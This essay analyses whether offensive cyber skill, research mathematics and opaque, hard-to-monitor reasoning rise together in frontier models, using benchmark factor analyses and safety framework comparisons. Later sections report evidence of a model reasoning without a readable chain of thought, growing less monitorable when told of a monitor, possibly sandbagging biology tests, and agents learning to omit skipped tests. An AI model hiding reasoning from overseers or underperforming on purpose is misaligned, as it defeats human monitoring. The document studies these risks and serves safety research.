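GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of cyber skill and research mathematics, and it could also do more reasoning without writing it down. Comparing two models can't show whether the three properties generally rise together, so researchers need scores for many models on the same tests. Such scores exist for ordinary benchmarks, and several groups have used them to study whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

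The question comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) stresses that general intelligence in this sense means that abilities are correlated, not just that there are many of them. Researchers therefore have to compare many models to find a general factor, because one model's long list of skills is not evidence of it.

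### How to extract a general factor

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The most common method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first component. If this component accounts for most of the variation, a single number per model is nearly enough to reconstruct the table. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation.

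Here are invented scores for six models, in order of release:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 10 | 20 | 32 | 41 | 55 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 18 | 25 | 40 | 47 | 63 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.99, where 1 would mean they fall exactly on a straight line. For the analysis, we convert each score to the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average for that test. Model F is 1.58 standard deviations above average in cyber and 1.56 above in mathematics, so a single number describes both scores closely. With two tests that have a positive correlation *r*, the first principal component accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance, which is 99.6% here and would be 50% if the tests were uncorrelated.

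With ten unrelated tests, the first component would account for about a tenth of the variation in scores, or a little more by chance. Researchers often check for chance with parallel analysis, in which they repeat the analysis on a table of random numbers of the same size and keep only the real components that are larger than the random ones.

A weakness of PCA is that it treats the quirks of individual benchmarks as part of the pattern it summarises. For example, a model may know the answers but lose marks on one benchmark because it writes them in the wrong format. Factor analysis, a closely related method, gives each benchmark its own error term, which can absorb such a loss. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) prefers factor analysis for this reason, since small changes in the phrasing of a prompt are known to affect scores.

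Both methods work best on a nearly full table, and real tables are mostly empty, because testers rarely go back and run old models on new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Their model of a score is an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If one model scored 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, the new one must be much harder. A second model that was tested only on the new one and scored 60% must be stronger than the first, and the curve gives an estimate of its score on the old one.

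The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks, uses this method. It gives each model a single value of *C*, so it assumes a general factor. Comparing the fitted curves with the real scores tests that assumption, and Epoch reports a very close match.

### One factor or several

Early studies disagreed about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The *ADELE technical blog* labels them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and reports that Ilić found only one general factor in the same year. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too few kinds of ability.

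More recent work has mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis did not support keeping a second. Each benchmark's correlation with that factor (its loading) was above 0.76.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured a smaller share of the variance, about half. Epoch used a more varied set of benchmarks, including video, games and computer use, which probably explains much of the difference. It also filled gaps in its table with estimates from similar models. All the benchmarks had positive and fairly even weights in the first component. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, had the highest at 0.30, and FrontierMath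 Tier 4 had 0.19.

Models differ mainly in overall ability. But a claim about three particular properties depends on the differences that remain after accounting for overall ability, and the studies' findings on those differences conflict.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) studied 77 open models from 21 families and found a second component that emphasised mathematics and coding together, and a third that was mostly programming. Offensive cyber work requires a lot of programming, so on this evidence one might expect cyber skill and mathematics to rise and fall together even among models of equal overall ability.

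Epoch's second component suggests the opposite. It separates agentic tasks, in which the model operates a computer or does office work over many steps, from vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic's models clustered at the agentic end, while GPT-5 and other OpenAI models were at the other end. Breaking into a network is also an agentic task. If cyber skill belongs with the other agentic tasks, then among models of equal overall ability, those better at hacking would tend to be worse at mathematics.

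Neither pattern is firmly established. Epoch's second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise, and Ruan and colleagues studied older and weaker models on easier tests. When *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated their analysis with 32 benchmarks, the first five components explained about 97% of the variance, but most no longer had a clear topic. The fourth came closest to having one, as it combined mathematics and coding.

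A later extension of Epoch's index gives each model four abilities instead of one and predicts held-out scores much better. It groups FrontierMath with tests of scientific knowledge and separates it from long agentic tasks. But only 6% of its table contained scores, and repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after the analysts added some assumptions. One was that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. This is sensible, but it pushes all four abilities upwards together, so the result is a poor test of whether they rise together.

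The benchmarks weighted most heavily in Epoch's two components don't test offensive cyber skill or measure opacity. No published factor analysis appears to include cyber skill, research-level mathematics and opaque reasoning together. The existing studies give a reason to expect cyber skill and mathematics to rise together, since most abilities do, but they give little guidance on opacity, which isn't an ability that benchmarks usually reward.

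### Why rising scores prove little

The six invented models looked like excellent evidence for a link, with a correlation of 0.99. But the gains from each model to the next look quite different:

| | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to E | E to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in cyber | 10 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 15 |
| Gain in mathematics | 13 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 16 |

The gains in cyber and mathematics from one model to the next correlate at −0.20, so an unusually large gain in cyber did not predict a large gain in mathematics. In the steps to C and E, cyber improved by an average amount or more while mathematics improved by much less than usual. The reverse happened in the step to D.

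The first correlation is so high because both scores rise over time. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. That correlation doesn't show that tall children learn words faster, which would have to be checked by comparing children of the same age.

The gains don't prove independence either. There are only five, so the measured correlation of −0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.9 and 0.8. Gains are also noisier than levels, because each one contains the errors of two scores. Six models from one series are too few to answer the question either way.

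Real benchmark tables have the same problem with time. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although their method used no information about dates. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between how pairs of benchmarks rank models, but warned that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates. METR's time-horizon test, for instance, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. In a separate note, Epoch AI says this helps explain some of the high correlations for FrontierMath too, even where current models differ.

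Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was only a little higher within a category (0.79) than between categories (0.68). These two figures are reversed in Epoch's description of its method, but the order here matches its summary and is what most people would expect.

A rough calculation shows that general capability is enough to explain the typical correlation between benchmarks, without a special link between any two skills. The median benchmark correlates at 0.90 with ECI. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.90 with the index and share nothing else, they should correlate with each other at about 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The 0.90 is a little too high because the index includes the benchmarks themselves. At 0.85, the product would be 0.72, almost exactly the median that Epoch observed.

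A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 between cyber and mathematics scores would thus be unremarkable. To show a specific connection between the two, a researcher would have to predict each model's cyber and mathematics scores from its general capability, then check whether models that score higher than predicted on one also tend to do so on the other. The same method would work for opacity. It would require dozens of models, preferably released within a few months of each other by different developers.

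### How few models have all three measurements

The published figures fall far short of that. The table below lists results for ten recent models. A dash means that the figure is missing from the table, though the developer may have published it elsewhere.

| Model | Cyber | Erdős conjectures solved, of 68 | No-CoT time horizon | CoT controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy | – | – | – |
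| GPT-6 Astra | 38% on FrontierCyber | 2 | 30.9 minutes | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% on FrontierCyber | 0 | 3.6 minutes | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks | 0 | just over 3 minutes, on a broader test | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% on AISI's expert tasks | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% on AISI's expert tasks | – | – | – |
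| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% on AISI's expert tasks | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | – | 50%, on mostly easier questions |

Only three of the ten models, all from OpenAI, have a figure for all three properties. Only Astra and Sol have results from the same test for each property. GPT-5.5's 71.4% on AISI's narrow tasks can't be compared with Astra's 38% on FrontierCyber, because AISI's tasks are much easier than FrontierCyber's attacks on current products.

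The mathematics column can't rank most of the models either. Four of the five that attempted the Erdős set solved none of its problems, but they may still differ a lot in mathematical ability. FrontierMath Tier 4 has the opposite problem, because Astra's score is almost at the maximum.

The change from GPT-5.5 to Sol suggests that the properties don't all rise together. Sol was better at cyber work, coming close to finishing The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that GPT-5.5 completed in only a few of its attempts. Controllability rose almost tenfold, but the no-CoT horizon seems to have barely changed, from just over 3 minutes to 3.6. The horizon then rose more than eightfold from Sol to Astra. This is only weak evidence, because GPT-5.5's horizon comes from a much wider mix of tasks than Sol's. If the difference is real, controllability and the no-CoT horizon can change separately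 even though people use both as signs of opacity, and opacity is not a single property that can be compared with the others.

### Opacity measured with mathematics

AISI measures the horizon with competition mathematics, so part of its connection with mathematical ability is built into the measure. Suppose an old model solves 60% of a set of problems with written working and 30% without, while a new model solves 90% and 45%. The new model's higher score without writing would give it a longer horizon. But both models need to write for half of the problems they can solve, so the new model is better at mathematics and no less dependent on writing. The rise from 30% to 45% still matters to a safety team, because there is no written reasoning to monitor on any of those problems.

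Researchers could reduce the overlap by reporting accuracy with and without written reasoning on the same problems, or by measuring unwritten reasoning on other subjects. The follow-up to *Think Fast* included some tests on other subjects, and Astra's gain on competitive programming showed that its progress went beyond mathematics.

This problem affects controllability less, because a model gets credit for following the rule even if it solves the task badly. But stronger models are generally better at following awkward instructions, so even with a perfect test, a correlation between controllability and cyber skill might reflect only general capability.

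### What did not rise with Astra

If everything had improved equally between Sol and Astra, there would be no reason to single out cyber skill, mathematics and opacity. Biology is a useful comparison, because OpenAI and outside testers ran both models on many of the same biological tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, provided some of the results that OpenAI published with Astra:

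| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Virus entry into cells | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| WCB, another SecureBio test | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Effects of mutations on the human protein SHP2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| ReproBAIT, on rebuilding biological AI models from papers | 69% | 83% |

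In the AAV test, the model gets 5,000 variants of the virus's shell with measurements of how well each one packages, and has to predict the results for 1,100 more. The score is the rank correlation between its predictions and the real results, so 1 would mean a perfect ordering. A simple baseline built on a protein model scores 0.288. Both OpenAI models score much higher, but Astra does almost exactly as well as Sol, even though it had more than twice as many successes on FrontierCyber.

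Astra's scores did rise on two of the tests, ReproBAIT and SHP2. In ReproBAIT, an agent has to reproduce published AI models, so it tests programming as much as biology, and a gain there fits with Astra's gains in software. (Astra's ReproBAIT score comes from a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.) The gain on SHP2 is harder to explain this way, because in that test, as in the AAV test, the model has to predict laboratory measurements from examples. Astra also got the highest scores SecureBio has seen so far on two virology tests, about 58% on each. Astra therefore improved at some biology, and the tests on which it did and didn't improve don't divide neatly into computing and biology.

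Epoch has suggested a good way to check how general the general factor is: find an unusual benchmark that models can't have seen in training and see whether it correlates with other benchmarks. OpenAI's newer biology tests come close to this, because scientists supplied unpublished data for them. They showed a gain on SHP2 and none on cell entry. Two tests can't settle the question, but they suggest that a jump in cyber skill and mathematics need not extend to every kind of scientific problem.

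The flat scores could have other causes. The AAV data may contain too little information for any model to do much better. SecureBio's knowledge scores leave out any question the model refuses, and Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of OpenAI's own biology tests. If it also refused more of SecureBio's questions, the two models' percentages may cover different sets of questions. Astra's score would then understate its knowledge if the refused questions were the easier ones, and overstate it if they were the harder ones.

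Astra was better than Sol at AI self-improvement, although both models were rated below OpenAI's High threshold for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed Sol below High, and Astra remained there. Astra found the cause of 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve, and did meaningfully better than Sol. It also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model.

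Programming and AI research improved in the same step as cyber and mathematics, and biology improved in some areas. This evidence fits a broad advance in technical problem-solving better than a specific link between the three properties.

### The next model in the series

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. It was the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's safety document for the model. OpenAI also reported that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

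The cyber results were less consistent. AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, and the model finished Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, but Irregular's tests showed no improvement. Mowshowitz reads the document as showing that cyber capability rose moderately. OpenAI's biology scores hardly changed overall, but Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements.

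Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the biology tests and held back. If so, the flat scores would result from the opacity that the comparison is supposed to examine, and biology could not serve as a control. His main evidence is that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and gave some odd answers to outside testers. That makes deliberate underperformance possible, but the scores would also be flat if the model had simply not learned much more biology.

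Cyber skill and opacity both seem to have increased again in this second step, which is consistent with a loose connection between them. The step adds no evidence about mathematics without scores for both models on the same test. Both steps also involve the same family of OpenAI models, so any peculiarity of OpenAI's training would show up in both.

A comparison across companies would be more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are a promising pair because, according to Mowshowitz, Epoch's index put them almost level on general capability. Testers could give both models the same cyber, mathematics and no-CoT tests. If Fable 5.2 matched GPT-6.2 Astra at cyber work and mathematics but had to write out far more of its reasoning, opacity would seem more likely to result from how OpenAI builds its models than to come with high capability in general.

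## Why the three might share causes

Whether cyber skill, mathematical ability and opacity keep rising together depends on why all three rose in Astra. If a single change in training caused all three, the next model will probably show the same pattern. If several unrelated changes happened to coincide, a developer might be able to keep some and drop others. The main candidates are better pretraining, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, training for long agentic work, pressure to write less, and the design of the network, and more than one could have contributed.

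### Better pretraining

Larger networks trained on more text tend to be better at almost everything. Pachocki sees growing computing power as the main driver of machine intelligence, and new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. On this view, cyber and mathematical skill improved together because more computing power improved most abilities.

Pretraining could also make a model more opaque. Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. One is that better pretraining makes models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all." Another is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Size seems to contribute to this ability. In its March 2026 study of CoT controllability, OpenAI found that the larger models in two open-weight families had somewhat more control. The effect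 tapered off at larger sizes, though, so size alone is unlikely to explain Astra's leap over GPT-5.6 Sol.

The content of the pretraining data may also matter. Recent data probably includes more public discussion of how developers monitor chains of thought, so a model may learn during pretraining that developers read its reasoning. Nobody has shown that this affected Astra, but *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) lists data sources among the things that might weaken monitorability.

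The main problem with this explanation is that better pretraining should also have improved Astra's results in biology, but its scores on several biological tests barely changed.

### Tasks that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning needs very many marked attempts, so it works best when marking is fast, inexpensive and hard to fool. Proofs in Lean can be marked this way, and so can much security work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concentrated on memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program handles its memory, partly because a standard tool can separate real flaws of this kind from imaginary ones. They sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real. They were explaining what they chose to test, not how Anthropic trains its models, but being easy to check would also make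 such tasks convenient for training.

Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. This explanation fits the biology results better than pretraining does. Testing whether a new variant of a virus's shell packages well requires a laboratory experiment, and no one can run millions of those. The fit is imperfect, because Astra did improve at predicting the effects of mutations on the protein SHP2, which also depends on laboratory data.

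A single bad step can also ruin a long proof or exploit. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, it succeeds about 1% of the time at 80% reliability per step and about 36% of the time at 95%. A moderate improvement in reliability could therefore make both skills seem to appear suddenly at about the same time.

Anthropic saw a jump of this sort between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, but it turned those it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. On another internal benchmark, of about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten fully patched targets.

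### Trained for, or a by-product

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and point out that the improvements that help a model patch a flaw also help it exploit one. Logan Graham, who heads the company's frontier red team, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). He called the model "extremely autonomous" and connected its security skills to its reasoning.

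This is plausible, but it is a developer's account of its own model, without a comparison between versions trained with and without security tasks. The word "explicitly" also leaves open whether some of the training involved security indirectly. A model that practises repairing programs has to read unfamiliar code, guess what is wrong, run the program and revise the guess. Finding a vulnerability involves much the same work. Mythos Preview's cyber skill may therefore be a by-product of heavy training in programming, which is a narrower claim than saying it comes with intelligence in general.

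Even less is known about Astra's training. OpenAI's system card describes it only in broad terms, as reinforcement learning on top of diverse data, so the card doesn't show whether the training included security tasks.

OpenAI has said more about mathematics. Pachocki writes that the company believes it could make its models better at mathematics research specifically, but does not prioritise this because it considers AI self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. If so, Astra's new theorems would also be largely a by-product.

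The remark is about research, however, not mathematics in general. Reasoning models are commonly trained on problems with checkable answers, and Pachocki doesn't say that OpenAI avoids them. Two days after he published the essay, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, which had taken thousands of agents. The company is clearly willing to spend a lot on using its models for mathematics, even if it doesn't train them specifically for it.

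### Long work with tools and other agents

Developers increasingly train models on tasks that involve many rounds of planning, running commands and recovering from mistakes. These skills help with long proofs and are essential for breaking into a network. The effect showed when Anthropic staff with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

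This kind of training may also affect what a model writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI avoids grading the chain of thought so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. It hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to make it presentable. But agents now write to people, other agents and tools in the middle of their reasoning, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. According to Pachocki, this blurs the boundary OpenAI wants to preserve between supervised messages and unsupervised reasoning.

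Suppose training penalizes an agent whenever it tells a colleague that it skipped a test. The agent may learn to run the test, or it may learn to stop mentioning skipped tests, both in its messages and in its private reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists such indirect effects as one of four threats to readable reasoning, along with direct pressure on the chain of thought, drift away from legible English, and a shift to reasoning in the network's internal states.

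There is little public evidence on how much this contributed to Astra's decline. It could explain why Astra leaves things out, but it does not explain well the compressed phrases that AISI found hard to understand, because practice at writing to other people should make a model's prose clearer.

### Shorter reasoning and more loops

Every token costs money and takes time to generate, so developers have a reason to reward brevity. In a simple scheme, a correct answer might earn 1 point minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens. A correct answer that took 2,000 tokens would earn 0.8 and one that took 6,000 would earn 0.4, so training would favour the shorter one. Other methods set a budget based on the difficulty of the problem, or compare each answer with the shortest correct one so far. All of these methods push a model to shorten its reasoning without controlling what it removes, so it can cut repetition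 or information that a monitor needs.

Experiments have not settled which happens more. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested three such methods on three reasoning models and found that they did not always cause harm. It also describes two earlier studies with different results. In one, a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, although the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. In the other, a penalty on reasoning chains above a fixed length reduced monitorability, but the study used only toy tasks.

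Astra's shorter chains of thought could result from OpenAI rewarding brevity, but also from the model being able to do more reasoning without writing it down. Pressure to write less would explain only the opacity, not why a model would get better at proofs or exploits.

Looping, by contrast, could contribute to all three, because the extra computation before each token can also help a model solve harder problems. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't account for the increase in controllability. But it doesn't rule them out as a cause of Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which extra depth would probably affect most directly.

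The five causes make different predictions about the next model:

| If the main cause is | The next model should show |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | gains in most subjects, including biology, and more unwritten reasoning even before reinforcement learning |
| Automatic marking | large gains in proofs, exploits and programming, and small ones where marking requires a laboratory or an expert's judgement |
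| Long agentic work | larger gains on network intrusions than on short puzzles, and more omissions in reasoning that is mixed with messages |
| Pressure to write less | shorter chains of thought, with little loss of monitorability at equal length |
| Looping | more unwritten reasoning than in equally capable models without loops |

GPT-6.2 Astra should have been a chance to check some of these, but its conflicting biology results leave even the simplest comparison unclear.

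### The dispute over Astra's decline

OpenAI says Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it became more capable. The system card reports that the increase in controllability correlates with the increase in the model's ability to work without a chain of thought. Korbak, who has been investigating the cause at OpenAI, says this correlation is strong across a few generations of models. The company is also "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of chains of thought.

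Direct grading of the chain of thought would be the most worrying cause. If a grader penalises bad thoughts, a model can earn a better score by behaving better or by writing thoughts that look better. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) warned about the second outcome. Anthropic has acknowledged accidentally putting this kind of pressure on chains of thought, and before Astra its Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did. The accidental pressure may explain that difference, though nobody has established that it does.

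No-CoT ability could itself produce controllability. If a model can answer a question without writing out its reasoning, its chain of thought can contain anything, including alternating capitals or a description of a wooden desk. A controllability test that uses such questions therefore partly measures no-CoT ability. Testers could check this by giving the same instructions with problems that the model cannot solve without writing. If this explanation is right, control should weaken as reasoning gets longer, and AISI found that Astra's control falls considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

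The correlation itself is weaker evidence, since it rests on a few models from one company and both abilities were rising over time. It also fits poorly with the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol, where controllability rose sharply but the no-CoT horizon apparently did not.

Some outside readers of the system card think something besides capability must have changed, partly because of the size of the drop. One estimated that Astra's general capability should have given it a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but AISI measured 30.9. The expected range is a guess, and contamination may have inflated the measurement. If the true horizon is 15 minutes, the low end of a later estimate's likely range, it could be less than twice what general capability would predict. If AISI's figure is right, it could be about six times as long. General capability doesn't seem to explain the whole result, but it's hard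 to say how much is left unexplained.

Their case also rests on where the drop occurred. Monitorability fell most in tests of destructive actions, covert side tasks and health advice, where there might be something to hide, and hardly at all in some harmless tests. Most of this pattern doesn't hold up, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence. The length of the reasoning explains most of the gap for covert side tasks and one of the health tests. In the other health test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's influence more often than Sol's did, which would be unlikely if Astra were concealing that influence. The clearest remaining case is the drop in tests of destructive actions.

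In one test, Astra became harder to monitor after OpenAI merely told it about the monitor, which suggests some sensitivity to being watched, though a similar notice made no difference in a test of deliberate underperformance. But when OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning on programming problems easier to monitor, it apparently couldn't, which suggests that it hadn't simply been choosing to leave things out.

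### Reinforcement learning and control

OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning reduces models' control over their chain of thought, which makes the dispute harder to resolve. The study tested 13 reasoning models, and none of the frontier models among them scored above 15.4% for controllability. Control fell as models reasoned for longer, and in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, it fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Astra's controllability instead rose, especially during reinforcement learning.

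The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The small model was trained on mathematics, as its name indicates, and such training does not reward obeying an unrelated rule about wording. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) found the same tension more widely, with models trained for reasoning often following users' instructions less well, especially in long responses. Astra's training covered much more than mathematics. If it included many tasks with detailed instructions, learning to follow them could also have made Astra better at following instructions about its chain of thought.

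Another possible explanation is the length of the reasoning chains. Reinforcement learning has often taught models to write more, and longer chains are harder to control. If Astra instead learned to write less as training went on, that alone would raise its score. But length can't explain the whole difference, because Astra scored far higher than Sol even on chains of similar length.

OpenAI said in March that it didn't understand why controllability was so low, so it had no firm basis for expecting controllability to stay low. The timing counts against pretraining as a complete explanation. If better pretraining were enough, most of the control should have been present before reinforcement learning began.

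Greater capability probably explains much of Astra's decline, but the published evidence doesn't show that it explains nearly all of it. OpenAI's denials are narrower than they first appear. The system card rules out significant *direct* grading, and three days later Pachocki acknowledged that supervision of messages was blurring the line around the reasoning. So even by OpenAI's own account, its training methods play some part. That would be the better news, because developers can change how they train models. If capability alone makes models harder to monitor, every developer will run into the problem at about the same level of capability.

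### Whether developers can separate them

The three properties don't always appear together. Opus 4.6 could find flaws but couldn't exploit most of them. In OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, control over the chain of thought, which is one sign of opacity, collapsed during training in mathematics. At least in a small model, then, such training doesn't automatically produce that sign.

A developer could try to hold back cyber skill by filtering exploits and writing about security out of the training data. If Anthropic is right that the skill comes from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, this might only delay it. To go further, the developer would have to limit the model's ability to read and debug programs, which would make it much less useful for ordinary software work, including patching flaws. Measuring that loss exactly would require a pair of models that differ only in this respect.

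A developer could also build specialised models. A system that only writes Lean proofs does not need to be able to operate a computer network. It would have a narrower range of abilities, and might also be worse at some mathematics, since the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture was a general-purpose one. Building a specialised prover would not slow the growth of cyber skill in the general models that developers would presumably keep selling alongside it.

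Opacity looks like the easiest of the three to change on its own, because developers can train for readable reasoning. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, which measures how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a model answers yes half the time and no half the time, reasoning that lets a reader predict every answer carries one bit of information about the answer, while reasoning that leaves the reader guessing carries none. The method uses no labels of good or bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor's criteria.

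The method recovered useful evidence from models whose reasoning had been compressed or that had learned in training to obscure it, and it could raise monitorability above its original level. It also made the text omit less of the relevant reasoning. Still, reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without revealing what caused it. It is also unclear whether the gains survive further training or are compatible with short chains of thought. If the gains require longer chains, developers would have to pay for more tokens on every task.

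*Learning to Be Monitored* compares three other training methods on open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. The one that needs the least computing trains the model to imitate reasoning that a teacher model wrote in advance. The other two, reinforcement learning with a judge and a form of distillation applied only to the chain of thought, need new attempts from the model throughout training, plus extra computing for the judge or teacher. Using a judge is also in tension with OpenAI's rule against grading chains of thought. Rewarding a model for revealing more is different from penalizing it for bad thoughts, but the model might still learn to write whatever the judge scores highly.

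A simpler option is to run Astra at higher effort, since much of the gap with Sol closes in longer chains. This costs more per task and doesn't help with influences that Astra leaves out however much it writes. Developers can also limit looping, as OpenAI says it has done, but they lose whatever performance the extra loops would have added.

OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs. Pachocki also wants to train monitors that read a network's internal states, which would provide something to inspect even when a model reasons without writing. According to the system card, there is "real uncertainty" about whether such efforts will keep pace with the models.

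## What co-occurrence means for deployment thresholds

Developers may eventually learn to keep a model's reasoning readable as its cyber skill grows. Until then, they have to decide whether to release models that are both dangerous and hard to monitor. Most rules for these decisions set a separate threshold for each dangerous skill. None of the main rules has a threshold for mathematics, and in nearly all of them opacity counts only as a possible weakness in a safeguard.

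### What the current rules count

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for its three tracked categories, one of which is cybersecurity. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a second group, the research categories, which OpenAI understands less well. These include sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation) and the ability to bypass safety mechanisms. Opaque reasoning is closest to this second group. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is a plausible route to severe harm. Opacity does no harm by itself, so it would not easily qualify.

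Opaque reasoning can still affect a release through the safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A monitor that can't follow a model's reasoning is a weaker safeguard, so the internal group that recommends safeguards should take this into account, but the framework does not specify how much weight to give it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about the whole standard for misaligned models: "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right goal at any level of danger, so the phrase gives no guidance about High in particular. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

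Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) puts less weight on fixed thresholds. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains how a model's capabilities and safeguards fit together and assesses the overall risk. This lets it consider a dangerous skill and a weak monitor together, which is an advantage over separate categories. However, the policy doesn't specify in advance what Anthropic must do about that combination.

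Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to including opacity in its thresholds. In February 2025 the company added two levels for *instrumental reasoning*, which here means a model's ability to understand its situation and get around oversight. At level 1, Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that the model would seriously undermine human control, so it runs an automated monitor on the model's written reasoning. At level 2, it can't rule this out even with the monitor. A model can therefore reach level 2 because monitoring has stopped working on it. The model's cyber skill doesn't affect this level, so the company still judges opacity and cyber skill separately.

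Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI covers the same four risks in a separate document written for the Code and Californian law. Opaque reasoning is most relevant to loss of control, but the Code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of an emerging safety measure.

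The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* suggests that the AI Act might cause trouble for Astra in Europe. The provisions it cites prohibit systems that manipulate people and require logs for high-risk systems. A log of an agent's actions can be complete even if the agent wrote no reasoning, so these provisions don't obviously set a standard for readable reasoning.

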